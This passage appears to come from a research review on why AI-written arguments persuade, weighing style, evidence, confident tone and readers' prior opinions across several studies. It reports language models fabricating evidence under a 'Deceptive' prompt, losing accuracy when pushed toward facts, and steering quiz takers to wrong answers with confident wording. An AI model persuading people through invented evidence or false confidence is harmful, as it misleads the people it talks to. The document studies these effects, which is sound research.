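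Claude 3 Opus might well have written arguments with different emotional content, and perhaps a different sentiment score, if Anthropic had used a different mix of prompts.

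## Competing accounts of why the arguments persuade

Claude 3 Opus and people worded their arguments differently, and Carrasco-Farré tries to explain the arguments' persuasiveness by their style. But the wording may not be what changed readers' minds. Other experiments suggest that persuasion depends on how much information a text contains, how confident it sounds, or what the reader already thought.

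### Style

Most of the research Carrasco-Farré reviews links easier texts with more persuasion, so he had to explain why the model's harder arguments were not less persuasive. He suggests that readers may think more about a demanding text and take the effort it requires as a sign of substance. Moral words may hold their attention, and words about harm and cheating may have extra force because people tend to give bad things more weight than equally good ones. He also wonders whether avoiding emotional language made the model's arguments look objective.

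This is a reasonable guess about people reading 250 words on a subject they know little about. They can't easily check the reasons, so they may well judge an argument by its style. But if difficulty and moral language both help, the model's arguments, which had more of both, should have scored higher than the human ones, and they scored slightly lower. Carrasco-Farré offers another explanation, that difficulty reduces persuasion and moral language makes up the loss. That fits the scores, but so would any set of effects that adds up to about zero, including no effect from either. His data give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

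He also draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. Elaboration is the thought a person gives to a message. People with the motivation and ability to think about a message take the "central route", weighing its reasons and thinking of questions and objections. People who lack either take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as the author's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. The theory predicts that opinions change more, and for longer, when people take the central route.

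Carrasco-Farré counts moral tone as a cue, but difficulty is harder to classify. A reader who takes long sentences as a sign of expertise is following a cue, but one who slows down and thinks because of them is on the central route, where the quality of the reasons should decide the outcome. A reader could also find long sentences too hard to follow and fall back on cues. The theory allows for all three responses, so it does not settle how difficulty affected Anthropic's readers.

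Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to raise elaboration directly. They had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on the place of teachers' political opinions in the classroom (1,819). Participants either read a single message, which was generic or tailored to them, or had a six-turn exchange. In the exchanges, GPT-4 either argued its case or used motivational interviewing, a technique that encourages people to find their own reasons for change. The researchers expected the exchanges to persuade most, because interaction should make people engage more with an argument. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither kind of exchange was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

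The experimental results count against the idea that deeper engagement makes LLM arguments persuasive, though not decisively. The experiments had enough participants to detect differences of two points or more, but two points is at least half of the whole effect, so they could have missed a smaller gain that still mattered. Replying to a chatbot also takes a different kind of effort from working through a long sentence.

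When Carrasco-Farré later commented for the Science Media Centre in Spain on the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, he stressed GPT-4's ability to tailor its message instantly and on a large scale, and did not mention complexity or moral words. That explanation fits an experiment in which GPT-4 sometimes had information about its opponent, but it can't explain Anthropic's results, because all three readers of an argument saw the same text.

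### Information

A simpler explanation is that readers respond to reasons and evidence. Anthropic found that rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logical reasoning and evidence. The Deceptive prompt, which let the models invent evidence, worked best overall. These results combine all five models, and Anthropic notes that the prompts' effects varied by model.

However, the ranking does not separate the effect of information from that of style. If it also holds for Claude 3 Opus, the harder Logical Reasoning and Deceptive arguments persuaded better than the easier Expert Rhetorics ones, as someone who thinks difficulty signals substance would also have predicted. The comparison gives less support to moral language as an explanation, because the most persuasive style, Deceptive, was the only one without a significant surplus of positive moral words.

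Counting syllables and moral words does not capture differences in the reasons that arguments give. In one pair that Anthropic published, both arguments supported regulating emotional AI companions and were equally persuasive, according to readers' ratings. Claude 3 Opus wrote about unhealthy dependence and social withdrawal, while the human author wrote about the artificial stimulation of hormones involved in attachment.

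Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the role of information on a far larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can". In others, they asked the model to use storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values), or facts and evidence.

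The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only about 1.4 points, and the moral reframing prompt did significantly worse than the basic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.77, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Across all the conditions, which also varied the model and its training, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

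This is the best evidence for any of the accounts because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, but they did not randomize the claims. Replies that concentrate on evidence may also be longer and sound more confident, so part of the apparent effect of the number of claims could come from other features like these. The failure of moral reframing also doesn't show that moral words are useless, because reframing is a strategy for a whole conversation and may have left less room for facts.

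The same experiments may help explain why Argyle and colleagues found that interaction adds little. In those experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added another 2.9. The results may differ because a free conversation lets a model bring in more facts, whereas Argyle and colleagues checked that the arguments were similar in content across their four approaches. The studies also differ in country, subject and model, so this is only one possible explanation.

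The emphasis on information lowered accuracy. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. To test whether falsehoods themselves made arguments more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt.

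Anthropic's success with the Deceptive prompt may be compatible with this result, though the two seem to conflict. The instruction to fabricate raised Llama's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of lying. It was also compared with a prompt that already asked for facts. None of Anthropic's other prompts asked for facts or statistics, so the Deceptive prompt may have worked best because it produced arguments full of specifics, true or not.

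Information is also a simple explanation for why people and Claude 3 Opus were about equally persuasive, since their arguments were each about 250 words long and had similar room for reasons.

### Confidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that LLMs persuade partly because their messages sound confident. In their main experiment, participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions while chatting with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had instructions to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

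When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. The gap was about 10 points when the persuader argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 points when the persuader argued for the right one.

Claude's messages differed from the human ones in some of the ways that Carrasco-Farré describes, and the differences were larger than in that study. Claude's messages averaged 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and had a readability grade of 8.2, compared with 3.5. A smaller share of the words in Claude's text were distinct, as expected in longer messages.

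Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for the features that mattered. The method first estimates how much more of a feature Claude used than people did (*a*). It then estimates how much compliance rises with that feature when the type of persuader stays the same (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, meaning the part of Claude's lead that the feature appears to carry. The researchers tested five features together:

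| Feature of the persuader's messages | Indirect effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 4.84 | 0.123 |
| Maximizers, such as "completely" | 1.41 | 0.005 |
| Boosters, such as "deeply" | 0.30 | 0.482 |
| Hedges, such as "maybe" | −0.18 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | −0.17 | 0.299 |

Of the five features, only maximizers, the words of extreme certainty, had a significant effect. But they accounted for 1.4 points of a total lead of 7.9 in this analysis, or less than a fifth. The estimate for the number of words is more than three times as large, but it is too imprecise to be significant, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 10.9. This is probably because nearly all of Claude's chats were much longer than the human ones. So length, or the extra reasons that a longer text can hold, may account for most of the lead. Readability was not among the features,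 so the analysis also can't show whether confidence or difficulty is the better explanation.

Even the result for maximizers is only suggestive. The researchers randomly assigned quiz takers to Claude or to a person, but they did not randomize the words the persuaders used. Persuaders with a strong case may be more likely to write "definitely", and their case would have persuaded without it. The analysis was exploratory and counted words without regard to context, so "not completely sure" would count as certainty. Claude also hedged less than people did. If confidence persuades, this should have helped, but hedging did not predict compliance. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

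Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers saw through one of these attempts, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while the same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Anthropic's readers saw only one text and could not learn from experience whether its author was reliable, so a confident tone may have worked better on them.

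### The reader

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, tried to predict from the text alone which of Anthropic's readers would change their minds. They counted a reader as persuaded if agreement rose by more than one point. They scored each argument on 55 features under 15 headings, such as evidence, politeness and sentiment. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to four-fifths of the ratings and tested it on the rest, where its predictions were right 53% of the time.

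Gong and colleagues' regression identified only 54% of the persuaded readers and about 53% of the others, which is close to chance. The published error rates imply that about a third of the readers in the test counted as persuaded, so always guessing "not persuaded" would have been right about 67% of the time. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers weighted the two outcomes equally instead of aiming for the highest accuracy. More powerful tools also predicted poorly. RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained on the same ratings, averaged 54% over ten runs, and GPT-4o classified almost every argument as persuasive.

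In their discussion, Gong and colleagues single out authority and credibility, a category that covers titles, institutions and an absence of hedging. Its positive effect is significant only at the 10% level. The clearest result is for the category they call propaganda, which includes loaded words, name-calling and talk of danger and loss. Arguments with more of it persuaded slightly less often (p < 0.01). This counts somewhat against Carrasco-Farré's suggestion that words about harm are especially persuasive. The results don't support the information account either, because the evidence category, which covers things like numbers, citations and named organisations, had an effect close to zero.

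The index does not directly test Carrasco-Farré's measures, since it contains neither moral foundations nor a readability grade. The nearest heading is style, which covers rare words, length and punctuation, and it had no clear effect. Gong and colleagues tested length by itself only on a different dataset of arguments from web debates, where it was the most useful of the 55 features. Length had less chance to matter in Anthropic's data because every author was aiming for about 250 words.

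Readers' prior opinions mattered a great deal. Of those who completely agreed with a claim at the start, 97% kept the same rating, as did 74% of those who completely disagreed. The 97% mostly reflects the scale, since nobody can go above 7, but the scale doesn't explain the 74%, because those readers could have moved up by as many as six points.

Gong and colleagues say they removed both groups before making their predictions. But their sample of 3,882 ratings is exactly the total for all the human and model arguments, so both groups may still have been in the final analysis. If so, the readers who hardly ever change their views would have made the texts look less important than they were.

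The text may affect readers even if it can't be used to predict how each of them will respond. If some feature raised the share of persuaded readers from 30% to 36%, it would be very useful to a campaign, but knowing about it would hardly help anyone guess a particular reader's response.

There is also evidence against a stronger version of this account, in which different readers need quite different arguments. If they did, tailoring arguments to each reader should make them much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of giving models information about the people they were talking to, and on average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Readers seem to differ more in how easily they are persuaded than in which arguments persuade them.

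### Where the accounts conflict and where they fit together

The accounts conflict most clearly over moral language. Carrasco-Farré expects it to help, but moral reframing did worse than a simple request to be persuasive, and the loaded vocabulary that Gong and colleagues measured was associated with less persuasion. Neither study counted moral words as he defines them, so a small benefit is still possible, but there is little evidence of one. There is hardly any evidence about the effect of difficulty, because none of these experiments varied it while keeping the reasons the same.

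The accounts disagree mainly about how much each factor matters. A reader's starting opinion could limit how far any argument moves them, while reasons and evidence could account for most of the persuasion among readers who are open to changing their minds. A confident tone and difficult language could add to the effect on readers who don't examine the reasons closely.

Information and confidence also overlap. A statistic is a confident statement, and a text full of facts leaves little room for hedging. An invented statistic contains no real information, but it looks like evidence to a reader who can't check it. One reader may weigh it carefully and be misled, while another may just be impressed that there is a number. In the elaboration likelihood model, the first reader takes the central route and the second takes the peripheral route, but both could move from 4 to 5 on Anthropic's scale.
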